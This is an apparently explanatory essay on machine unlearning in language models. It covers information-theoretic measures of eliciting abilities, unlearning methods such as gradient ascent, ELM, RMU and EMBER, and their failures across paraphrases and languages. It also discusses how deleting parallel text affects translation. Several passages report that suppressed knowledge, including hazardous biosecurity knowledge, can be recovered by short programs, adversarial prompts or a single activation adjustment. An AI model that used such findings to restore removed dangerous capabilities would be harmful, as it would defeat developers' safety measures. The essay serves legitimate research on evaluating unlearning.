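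Skills are harder to recover from a description. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He argued that if acting intelligently always required consulting a proposition first, then consulting that proposition intelligently would require another, and nobody could ever begin. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. For example, we recognise a familiar face without being able to say how. Polanyi also gave a formula for how sharply a cyclist must turn to stay upright at a given speed, and observed that learning the formula doesn't teach anyone to ride.

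But people can put part of a skill into words. Recipes and coaching help, even though the learner still has to practise. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson went further in 2001, arguing that knowing how to do something is knowing that a particular method is a way to do it, though the person must grasp this fact in a practical manner. An example in Yudkowsky's essay supports Polanyi's side, since someone who has only heard facts about beavers may fail to recognise one.

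A neural network's skills are never tacit in the strictest sense, because anyone who copies its weights, a finite list of numbers, has the whole skill. But that list may run to gigabytes, and a user who can only type a prompt needs a much shorter description. Researchers have tested how well a prompt can teach a skill by giving models grammar books for languages they had barely seen. Others have measured how much information it takes to bring out an ability when they can also change the weights.

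### How little it takes to bring out an ability

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much of the performance gain from fully fine-tuning a pretrained model can be recovered by training only a few of its parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Even at 32 bits each, the new values of 100 parameters take up only 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, so most of any ability they bring out must already have been in the pretrained model.

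Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure how much a model really learns from its fine-tuning examples. Imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of n questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, using a code that makes an answer shorter the more strongly the model expects it. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. The excess description length (EDL) is the length of Alice's whole message minus what n new answers would cost with the final model:

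EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode answer i just before the model trains on it, and L is the average number of bits needed to encode a new answer with the final model. Suppose Alice sends 100 answers, using 5 bits for each of the first ten and 1 bit for each of the rest, so her message is 140 bits long. If the final model encodes new answers at 1 bit each, 100 new answers would still take 100 bits. The model has therefore absorbed 40 bits that generalise.

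If the answers are random, the EDL is zero on average. A model that memorises a thousand telephone numbers stores about 33,000 bits, but the next number still takes 33 bits to encode. EDL therefore measures the information needed to restore a rule, but not arbitrary facts, for which a developer needs a measure of storage. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures how much random text fits into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapter stored at least 2 bits per parameter, so a telephone number would need about 17 adapter parameters.

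Donoway and colleagues try to distinguish eliciting an ability, which the model has but doesn't show, from teaching it. Each additional example contributes less than the one before when fine-tuning elicits an ability, but may contribute more at first when it teaches one, because the model can't generalise until it has seen enough of the parts. They report that teaching a model multiplication beforehand turned a teaching task into an eliciting one and cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper on the same measure, finds that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large share of a model's best performance.

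This suggests testing for removal by fine-tuning the altered model on growing sets of examples and checking whether the concept returns like an elicited ability or like a taught one. The test would be limited because EDL depends on the training method and doesn't count the information in the questions, which Bob already has. A user who knows to ask about 1600 instead of 2000 supplies information through the choice of question.

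Donoway and colleagues also overstate how much information one example can give. They write that an answer can give far more information about the underlying rule than the answer's own entropy (its average information content). A surprising answer can give many bits. For example, if only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", hearing "yes" gives 10 bits. But averaged over the possible answers, a yes-or-no answer can't give more than 1 bit about anything. Single examples can still be very informative in practice, because a worked solution in text contains far more than one bit.

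The measure closest to recovery cost comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with θ ≥ δ }

This measure resembles conditional Kolmogorov complexity, but the program must reach a level of performance instead of producing one exact output. The program may contain a prompt, training examples, or new weights, all of which count toward its length. The model itself is used to compress prompts and examples, so text to which it assigns high probability adds few bits.

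A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. Without such a program, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised a 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. The shortest programs used prompts and gave modest gains. Larger gains required training examples, and the longest programs contained new weights.

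Whether a short program was enough depended on what the model had already learned. The best program found for an untrained version of the 7-billion-parameter model reached 1.1% on the mathematics problems, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. Even after pretraining, one model needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach the best score. After its developers trained it further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. That training included examples from the same mathematics benchmark, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

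Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the same framework to judge how much an open-weight model helps with a dangerous task, by comparing the task's complexity with and without the model. A developer who had removed an ability would want the two to be almost equal. But nobody can compute the shortest program, and an experiment can only find one that works. Finding a short program proves that recovery takes little added information, while failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor. Their figures also leave out the data and computation used in the search. Once someone has done the search, they can post the resulting 545 bytes online for everyone else to use.

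## Unlearning across rewordings and languages

How hard it is to restore a removed concept depends on how the removal changed the weights. Most methods target the specific passages in a forget set, but the developer wants to remove the information in those passages, in any wording or language.

### Training in reverse

Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the words of the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. At each step, a program calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, instead moves the weights along the gradient of the loss on the forget set, which makes that text less probable.

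Gradient ascent on its own does nothing to protect the rest of the model. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, write the usual remedy, called gradient difference, as

L = −α₁ · CE(forget set) + α₂ · CE(retain set)

where CE is the cross-entropy and α₁ and α₂ are positive numbers that set the balance. Lowering L pushes the loss up on the forget set and holds it down on the retain set. The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so training can go on damaging the model long after the unwanted answers have stopped. Negative preference optimization, another common method, applies a penalty that fades as the forgotten text becomes less probable than it was in the original model. Rejection tuning trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the target.

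### The model as its own classifier

Gradient ascent makes some text less likely without specifying what the model should write instead. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, use the model itself to specify it. A model gives a passage about bioweapons one probability after a sentence that introduces the writer as an expert, and another after a sentence that introduces a novice. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), turns this difference into a target for the altered model:

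P_erased(X) ∝ P(X) · [P(X | novice) / P(X | expert)]^η

P is the original model's probability, X is a text, and η sets the strength. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the odds that a novice wrote X, so the model in effect classifies its own text.

Suppose a passage so far reads "a century year must also be divisible by", and the only possible continuations are "400" and "4". The original model gives "400" a probability of 60%, which rises to 90% after the expert sentence and falls to 30% after the novice one. With η at 1, "400" gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.2, and "4" gets 0.4 × 0.7/0.1 = 2.8. The target probability of "400" is therefore 0.2/3.0, or about 7%, well below the 30% it has after the novice sentence.

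Training then minimises two losses together:

L_erase = CE(P_new, P_erased) on the forget set

L_retain = CE(P_new, P) on the retain set

The new model learns to copy the adjusted probabilities on text about the concept and, through a retain term, the original probabilities on other text. Small models also need a third term to keep their writing fluent. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 58.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, before unlearning and 56.6% after. When it was trained without the retain term, its score fell to 23.6%, which is about what guessing would score.

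Gandikota and colleagues call the absence of the target knowledge "innocence". They test for it with multiple-choice questions and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the answers from the model's internal activity. On an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, their method, ELM, cut accuracy on biosecurity questions from 71.2% to 33.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 62.1% to 57.2%. RMU, an earlier method that scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject, left biosecurity accuracy at 49.4% and lowered the MMLU score much more.

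ELM trains a model to write as a novice would, but an expert could write that way without forgetting anything. The probes scored close to chance at every layer of the model that Gandikota and colleagues examined, which is some evidence that more than the style changed. Still, simple probes can miss information stored in some forms. All the tests were in English, and the behavioural measure of innocence used only multiple-choice questions.

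### When the question changes form

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested four question formats on facts about 200 well-known people: plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, and plain questions that the model had to answer one character at a time. The table gives the percentage by which the probability of the right answer fell in Llama 3, for the people it was supposed to forget and for other people.

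| Format | Rejection tuning: forget | Rejection tuning: keep | Gradient ascent: forget | Gradient ascent: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 58% | 48% | 42% | 8% |
| Fill in the blank | 34% | 29% | 49% | 21% |
| Multiple choice | 6% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| One character at a time | 19% | 14% | 15% | 4% |

Rejection tuning, which trains on questions and answers, works best on plain questions and hardly affects multiple choice. On plain questions, answers about people the model was meant to forget fell by 58%, but answers about people it was meant to remember also fell by 48%. The model seems to have learned mostly to refuse questions.

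Gradient ascent was more selective, but it was also less effective when the answer had to take an unfamiliar form. Training that makes "1947" less likely after "Stephen King was born in" doesn't directly make the letter A less likely, though A might stand for 1947 in a multiple-choice question. Such a question also displays the right answer, so some of the gap may arise because recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. That can't explain the result for answers spelled out one character at a time, because those questions reveal no more of the answer than the plain version does.

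A larger comparison is harder to interpret. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduced UGBench, which compares 13 unlearning methods. One of its data sets, TOFU, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. The authors are invented, so researchers can train a model that has never seen some of them and use it as a standard.

For a forget set of ten authors, Wang and colleagues measured the probability per word-piece that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to the right answers. After unlearning, this was 79–98% for the original questions and 53–71% for rephrased ones, depending on the method. For a model that had never seen those authors, the figures were 15% and 12%. The methods had barely removed the answers even for the wording they trained on, so the results are better evidence of weak forgetting than of forgetting that fails to spread to rewordings.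 When the forget set covered only two authors, gradient ascent lowered the figure for rephrased questions to 29%, against 15% for the model that had never seen them.

One method in the comparison trained the model to prefer "I don't know" while continuing to train it on the retain set. With ten authors to forget, the model's written answers to the original questions overlapped with the correct answers slightly less than did the answers of the model never trained on those authors. Judged by its written answers alone, it would seem to have forgotten them, but it still gave the correct answers a probability of 87% per token.

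### Why an update can miss a paraphrase

Write g(s) for the gradient of the loss on a sentence s. If a developer takes one small gradient-ascent step of size λ on s, the loss on another sentence s′ changes by approximately

λ · g(s) · g(s′)

where the second dot is the product of two vectors, which is large when they point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. The step therefore affects a paraphrase only as far as the two gradients agree. Nothing in the calculation refers to meaning.

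In a simplified model, each gradient is the sum of a part due to the fact and a part due to the wording. All these parts are at right angles to one another, and the wording part is three times as long as the fact part. The dot product of the unlearned sentence's gradient with itself is then 9 + 1 = 10. Its dot product with the gradient of a paraphrase is 1, because the two share only the fact, so the loss on the paraphrase rises a tenth as fast. For a sentence that states a different fact in the same wording, the dot product is 9, so the loss rises nine tenths as fast. Real gradients don't split this neatly, but the example shows how unlearning can damage an unrelated fact while having little effect on a paraphrase.

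*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in TOFU. After a model had unlearned ten authors, its gradients for questions asking for their full names were closer to its gradients for name questions about other authors than to those for different questions about the same ten. The comparison did not include paraphrases of the same fact, but it shows that sentence form can affect gradient similarity more than subject does.

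They also divided each answer into its stock phrasing ("The full name of the fictitious author born in…") and the name. As unlearning proceeded, the loss rose more on the stock phrasing than on the name. Suppressing the stock phrasing is an easy way to raise the average loss on a set of nearly identical sentences, but unlearning was not meant to remove that phrasing.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues then used GPT-4o to rewrite the forget set in varied sentence forms before unlearning. This balanced the loss between phrasing and names, and the model needed fewer steps to stop giving the names. It also did less damage, raising the average score on authors the model should have kept from 0.16 to 0.31. In the imaginary example above, averaging over nine paraphrases shrinks the wording part of the gradient from 9 units to 1, while the fact part stays at 1. The loss on a new paraphrase then rises half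 as fast as the loss on the forget set, instead of a tenth as fast. More paraphrases help, but a developer can't include every possible one.

The wording of the original training data also matters. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models facts about fictional people, stating each fact either once or in three different ways. They then applied unlearning and measured how well the models could complete descriptions used in neither training nor unlearning.

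Wu and colleagues found that facts the models had learned from three paraphrases were harder to remove than facts learned from one. Paraphrasing only the facts to be kept made removal easier, and unlearning also improved when all the facts were paraphrased. They suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more structured way. However, three paraphrases also give the model more exposure to each fact, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

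Unlearning was much harder when the training text mixed facts to remove and facts to keep within a paragraph. In most of these tests, unlearning single facts failed almost entirely, removing both kinds at about the same rate. It worked better when the developer wanted to remove everything in a paragraph, or when each fact had its own sentence.

Wu and colleagues worked with fine-tuned models, so their results may not apply to knowledge learned in pretraining. If they do, the leap-year rule looks hard to remove. Many pages state it in different words, and a typical page also discusses the solar year and Pope Gregory's reform, which the developer would presumably want the model to remember.

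### Hidden or deleted

In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined model weights to tell whether unlearning deletes a concept or only suppresses it. As a model processes a text, its layers add up many stored vectors, each of which makes some words more likely. A few of these vectors favour words that clearly belong together, such as "Harry", "wand" and "magic". Hong and colleagues identified 285 such concept vectors in two 7-billion-parameter models. They kept a vector only if adding random noise to it changed the model's answers about that concept and left answers about other concepts largely intact.

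Standard unlearning methods changed what the models wrote but barely changed the vectors. In one model, the old and new vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 (1 means they point in the same direction) after gradient ascent, gradient difference or training to prefer refusals.

Unlearning could have left a vector unchanged but stopped the model from using it, through changes elsewhere in the model. But Hong and colleagues also found that adversarial prompts which recovered the forgotten answers increased the activity of these same vectors. For these concepts, then, the model still had the knowledge and could use it. The benchmark covers only concepts with an easily identified vector, and even for those, the vector may hold only part of what the model knows.

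Wang and colleagues saw something similar in models altered by gradient ascent, where the first word of the right answer rose rapidly in the middle layers' ranking of likely next words. When researchers retrain altered models, they also often find that unlearning hid the knowledge rather than deleting it.

### Methods that aim at the concept

If the wording of the forget set is the problem, a developer could change the model's representation of the concept directly. Ye and colleagues redirect one concept to another. They record the internal activity that the name "Stephen King" produces, then alter a weight matrix in one layer so that this activity leads to the representation of Donald Trump. The model then answers questions about King with facts about Trump. The edit takes seconds and involves no training on the facts to be forgotten.

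On Llama 3, redirection cut the probability of right answers by 71% for plain questions and 60% for fill-in-the-blank questions. For people the model was supposed to remember, the probability fell by no more than 8% in any format. Redirection did better than the other methods compared on that model. But the cut was only 25% for multiple choice and 29% for answers spelled out by character, so the result depends on the form of the question. The edit also responds to the activity that a name produces, so a question that describes King without naming him may not trigger it.

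Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, define a concept as an entity together with every fact of the form (subject, relation, object) in which it appears, such as (Harry Potter, studied at, Hogwarts). A model has unlearned the concept if its output never completes one of these facts, except where the prompt has already supplied the fact. They ask the model to list what it knows about the target, train it to give those statements less probability, and ask again as it changes. The developer does not have to guess what the model knows, but the method can only reach facts that the model will state. The definition leaves out procedures, so it would not cover the leap-year rule or the regulator's weapon recipe.

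Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that earlier methods were editing the wrong part of the model, or at least too little of it. Before a model processes a text, it looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word. These vectors already contain some knowledge, so "Hogwarts" and "wand" have something in common before any further processing. The method, EMBER, approximates each embedding as a sum of features that several words share, identifies the features that belong to the target concept, and subtracts them:

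new embedding = old embedding − δ · (the part due to concept features)

where δ sets the strength. Only words associated with the concept change, at most 174 entries in Llama's vocabulary for any concept tested.

Across 18 concepts, EMBER alone reduced Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the target concept from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding noise of the same size to the same embeddings reduced it only to 76.9%, so the direction of the edit matters. The gain from combining EMBER with earlier methods varied. Adding it to RMU lowered accuracy from 43.4% to 29.9% on a small Gemma model, but only from 22.8% to 22.2% on Llama. When the models wrote their own answers, adding EMBER to RMU slightly increased how much they could still say about the target, but it preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

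After a combined edit to remove Harry Potter, Gemma no longer recognised the fictional Harry and could still answer a question about Prince Harry. But after an edit to remove Valentine's Day, Llama fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a "romantic" film. EMBER also does not remove a concept in every wording. Suslik and colleagues edited English tokens, and they point out that this would not suppress the concept when a user reaches it through tokens in another language.

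### Forgetting in one language, answering in another

The first studies of unlearning across languages were small. According to Farashah and colleagues, Lu and Koehn showed that misinformation introduced in one language can spread to other languages in a multilingual model, and that standard unlearning in English doesn't remove it from those languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the early results of unlearning in English and testing in translation as limited and inconsistent.

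Farashah and colleagues translated TOFU into ten languages and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all of them. They then made it forget two authors in one language at a time. The forgetting stayed mostly in that language, with some spread between related or widely used languages such as English and French. Three unlearning methods produced much the same pattern. Grammatical similarity predicted the spread best. General damage to the model followed a different pattern. For example, unlearning in French harmed the model's ability to predict Indonesian text more than French text.

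That model had learned every fact in ten languages, so removing one version may have left the other nine intact. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, avoided this problem by teaching a model the facts in a single language, then making it unlearn them in that language or a different one. The table shows how many points out of 100 the model lost when questioned in the language in which it had learned the facts.

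| Learned and questioned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in the original language removed nearly everything the test could detect. Unlearning in English removed about half of what the model had learned in German or Turkish, little of what it had learned in Russian, and nothing measurable of what it had learned in Chinese. Script seems to matter, since Turkish is unrelated to English but uses the same alphabet, while Russian is related but uses a different one. The effect was also weaker in the other direction, with unlearning in German lowering the English score by only 17 points.

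Even before unlearning, the facts hardly transferred between languages. A model that learned them in English scored 93 in English but between 10 and 15 in the other four languages. Forgetting might spread further for a concept such as the leap-year rule, which may appear in many languages in a model's pretraining data. Xiang and colleagues' main method also trains the model to prefer "I don't know", the kind of training that Ye and colleagues found most closely tied to the form of a question.

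Later work reports the same unevenness in other models. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 and found that forgetting often spreads between closely related languages but can weaken considerably across languages and scripts. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) argues that most studies only test whether forgetting spreads and don't distinguish requests to remove something everywhere from requests that concern one language. The regulator is plainly asking for removal everywhere, and in no experiment here does unlearning in one language come close to achieving that.

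Xiang and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after unlearning. The early and middle layers, where multilingual models seem to represent meaning in a form shared across languages, had changed little. Most of the change was in the later layers, which turn that representation into words of a particular language. A single adjustment to the internal activity, with no retraining, restored about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in one model and 90% in another, and it worked across languages. This is strong evidence that much of the knowledge was still in the weights. But if one adjustment can undo the suppression in several languages, it is unclear why unlearning in one language so often fails to suppress the knowledge in others.

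## Removing translation by removing translated text

To learn how a model connects its languages, researchers have deleted translated text from the training data and trained a model without it. Translating a sentence means finding another member of its paraphrase-closure, and the explicit evidence for that link is parallel text, which is text that appears with its translation, such as a thesis with its abstract in both English and French. Translation is an unusually clean test of removal because a program can find most parallel text, since a document in two languages looks different from a document in one. Finding everything in a training set that bears on leap years would be much harder.

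### Scoring a translation

Most of these experiments report a BLEU score, a measure that Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. BLEU compares a model's translation with a human one. It takes the fraction of the model's words that also occur in the human translation, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If these fractions are p₁ to p₄, the score is

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

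where B penalises translations that are too short. It equals 1 unless the model's translation has fewer words (c) than the human one (r), in which case it is e^(1 − r/c). Researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before computing the fractions.

If the human translation is "a century year must also be divisible by 400" and the model leaves out "also", all 8 of the model's words match, as do 6 of its 7 word pairs, 4 of its 6 three-word sequences and 2 of its 5 four-word sequences. With a length penalty of 0.88, the BLEU score is 61. A model that keeps "also" but writes "4" instead of "400" scores 86, even though it gets the rule wrong. BLEU measures shared wording, so a fall in the score doesn't show what kind of knowledge the model has lost.

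### Translations that nobody meant to include

Large language models can translate well even when their developers did not set out to teach them to. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for an explanation in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They found over 30 million translated sentence pairs between English and 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the passages contained two languages, and 0.34% contained at least one translated pair. Of 100 English–French passages they checked by hand, only 20 held ordinary translations. Another 24 held unrelated English and French text from the same web page.

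The accidental translations were good enough to train on. A conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

Briakou and colleagues then trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with and without the examples that contained translations, which made up 0.5% of the training data. They replaced the removed examples with other bilingual text. For translation into English from French, German, Italian and Spanish, the smaller model's score fell from 12.5 to 5.1. With five example translations in the prompt (few-shot prompting), it fell from 14.8 to 8.9. The larger model's score fell much less, from 24.0 to 22.2 without examples in the prompt and from 30.4 to 27.4 with them.

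Two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and Briakou and colleagues say the larger model was probably undertrained. But it still scored a striking 17.3 without examples when trained only on text their tools had labelled as English. They suggest it used foreign text the tools had missed and similarities between languages that share a script. Its ability to translate was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet.

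### The same sentences, together and apart

Deleting translations can also reduce the amount of foreign text in the training data, which might itself harm a model's ability to translate. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) separated the two effects in *Just Go Parallel*. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on mostly English text, plus many Indonesian and Chinese sentences with their English translations. In one condition, they placed each foreign sentence next to its translation. In another, they shuffled the English sentences so that a random one followed each foreign sentence. Both conditions used the same sentences and the same length of training.

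The table gives BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt. The last column is for a model that saw the paired sentences only at the end of training.

| Direction | None added | Apart | Together | Together, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Indonesian | 2.6 | 3.3 | 31.8 | 41.5 |
| Indonesian to English | 1.0 | 13.9 | 33.7 | 39.1 |
| English to Chinese | 0.8 | 3.8 | 23.2 | 32.6 |
| Chinese to English | 0.8 | 2.7 | 12.5 | 15.2 |

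The translations were still in the data after shuffling, since someone who knew both languages could have matched up the sentences. But the model learned little from them, except when translating from Indonesian. For a small model and a modest amount of foreign text, a developer could therefore remove most of the translation skill by shuffling sentences, without deleting any.

The order of training also mattered. When all the paired sentences came at the start, the ability to translate disappeared completely after they ran out. A model that ended its training on English-to-Indonesian pairs alone scored 44.2 in that direction without examples, but only 0.1 in reverse, which is worse than the model with no added pairs. It seems to have learned a one-way procedure rather than which words correspond, since knowing the correspondences should have let it translate in both directions to some extent.

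With enough text, however, a model can learn to translate even when sentences are separated from their translations. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on English web documents and their machine translations into French, drawing each document independently of its translation. The model scored 22.4 after 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Qorib and colleagues added sentences totalling only 4.5 billion tokens, including the English. The amount of text probably explains part of the difference, though French is also much closer to English than Chinese is. After 120 billion tokens, the same method scored only 9.1 with Swahili, compared with 19.3 with French.

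### Deleting two per cent of the documents

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed deletion experiment. The researchers collected 60 billion tokens of web text in each of English, German, Spanish and French, and combined the English text with each of the others. A program estimated the language of every sentence and flagged documents that mixed two languages, about 5% of the total. A language model then checked the flagged documents and confirmed about 2% as bilingual.

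Only 14% of those documents were parallel, or roughly 0.3% of all the text. They included doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages, online dictionaries and Airbnb listings. Another 72% were code-switching documents, which use two languages on the same subject without translating, as when an English article quotes a French song. In the remaining 14%, the passages in the two languages were unrelated.

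Shao and colleagues trained twelve models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch, four for each language pair. In each set of four, they trained one model on all the text, one on the text without bilingual documents, one with only the parallel documents added back, and one with only the code-switching documents added back. The table gives BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt.

| Direction | All text | No bilingual documents | Parallel put back | Code-switching put back |
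|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

Deleting 2% of the documents cut the models' reported average score by more than half, from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring a seventh of the deleted documents brought it nearly all the way back, to 20.2. Restoring the code-switching documents instead, which were five times as numerous, raised it only to 12.4 and didn't help with German at all. The last three averages are slightly lower than the scores in the table imply, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

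*OpenSeal* (2026) found a similar effect when adding parallel text in Southeast Asian languages to the training of an existing model. Replacing the Southeast Asian side of each pair with unrelated text in those languages lowered the score for translating out of English from 31.1 to 22.0 and the score for translating into English from 38.0 to 23.2. The score on a paraphrase recognition test fell by about two points, and scores on two reasoning tests did not change significantly.

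### What the models lost

Shao and colleagues examined a thousand English-to-German translations to see what had gone wrong. The model trained on all the text answered in German 87% of the time, but the model trained without bilingual documents did so only 44% of the time and otherwise mostly wrote English. Its German answers were also worse, scoring 7.7 compared with 17.4 for those of the other model.

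In a hundred German answers read closely, the model usually kept the gist but lost details. For example, it dropped "immediately" from "The students should receive a grant immediately" and turned a man's "kids" into his "family".

Although the model translated badly, it answered questions in one language from passages in another about as often as before. When the passage was in one language and the question and answer were in another, the share of exact answers fell only from 30.4% to 27.5%. When only the question was in a different language, the score rose slightly, from 21.7% to 23.2%.

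Scores on a range of reading and reasoning tests also barely changed, but these are weaker evidence. Most of the tests use one language at a time, so they don't require any link between languages. Several scores were also close to what guessing would give, so they had little room to fall. On a yes-or-no test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, for instance, the models scored between 48% and 56%.

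To explain why translation suffered so much more than question answering, Shao and colleagues looked at the models' internal activity. They measured how often the closest match to an English sentence, among sentences in the other language, was its translation, and they did the same for single words. In the middle of the network, deleting bilingual documents lowered this rate only from 93.7% to 92.5% for sentences, but from 68.7% to 55.1% for words. In an earlier layer, the rate for words fell from 40.7% to 19.7%.

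On their account, a model can learn from text in separate languages alone to represent a sentence and its translation in much the same way. That is enough for answering questions, but translation also requires precise matches between words, which parallel text supplies. This explanation fits the errors well, since a model that matches sentences well but words poorly should keep the gist of a sentence and lose the word "immediately".

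But poor word matches don't obviously explain why the model so often answered in English, even after five examples of German translations. Models can also learn from parallel documents that a passage in one language may be followed by the same passage in another. A model that has rarely seen this pattern may not recognise that a prompt calls for translation. Qorib and colleagues' results with one-way models also suggest that models learn the task as well as the vocabulary from parallel text. Shao and colleagues didn't test whether repairing the word matches alone would restore translation, so their evidence can't separate these explanations.

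### Shared meanings without shared text

Other experiments support the claim that models can learn a shared representation of meaning without much parallel text. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters on English and Finnish, two very different languages. Parallel text made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training data. In all four models, the middle layers represented English sentences and their Finnish translations in closely related ways, and a measure of the correlation between them peaked at about 0.7.

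They also added a fixed vector to each model's internal activity to make it continue English stories in Finnish. The model with no added parallel text wrote Finnish about as fluently as the others, and its continuations were still related to the story. Parallel text seemed only to speed up sharing between languages early in training and to reduce the number of neurons specific to one language.

Leino and Tiedemann did not test translation, so their result doesn't conflict with the collapse that Shao and colleagues found. They also concede that their ordinary web text may have contained translations. That seems likely, since their Finnish came from the same web collection in which Shao and colleagues found bilingual documents in other languages.

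*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by studying models that each learned a single language. English made up at most 0.1% of the training text of the non-English models in the main analysis. Each model represents sentences in its own way, so the English model's representations can't be compared directly with the German model's. Zhou and colleagues used about 4,000 translated sentences to fit a rotation, which turns all the points in a space without changing the distances or angles between them. With the rotation, a new sentence's closest match among about a thousand candidates was its translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it.

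They then tested whether one model could use another's representations. While the German model read a sentence about the capital of one country, they replaced its internal activity at the country's name with rotated activity from the English model reading the name of a different country. This made the second country's capital a more probable answer in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself and about 50% for random activity. In four other languages, the rotated activity worked in at least 66% of cases. Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the model's prediction, but they only measured whether the new answer became more probable, which is a weaker result.

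As in the experiment by Shao and colleagues, sentences matched better than words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between models was 0.76 for sentences and 0.36 for words. The models had no parallel text to learn from, so the resemblance must come largely from the languages themselves and the world they describe, which a developer can't filter out.

A shared code may also exist before it shows in a model's answers. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, without deliberately adding parallel text, and saved it 200 times during training. When asked to translate single words, the model at first mostly copied words from the prompt. It began to translate words that had no spelling in common with their translations only after about 11 billion tokens.

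The researchers then combined the first and last layers of the finished model with middle layers from earlier versions. With middle layers from about halfway through training, the combined model was 90% as accurate as the finished one, while the unaltered model from that point was clearly worse. The middle layers had by then learned most of what they needed, but the first and last layers could not yet use it. Even the finished model translated only 32% of the words correctly, and its training text contained some accidental translations.

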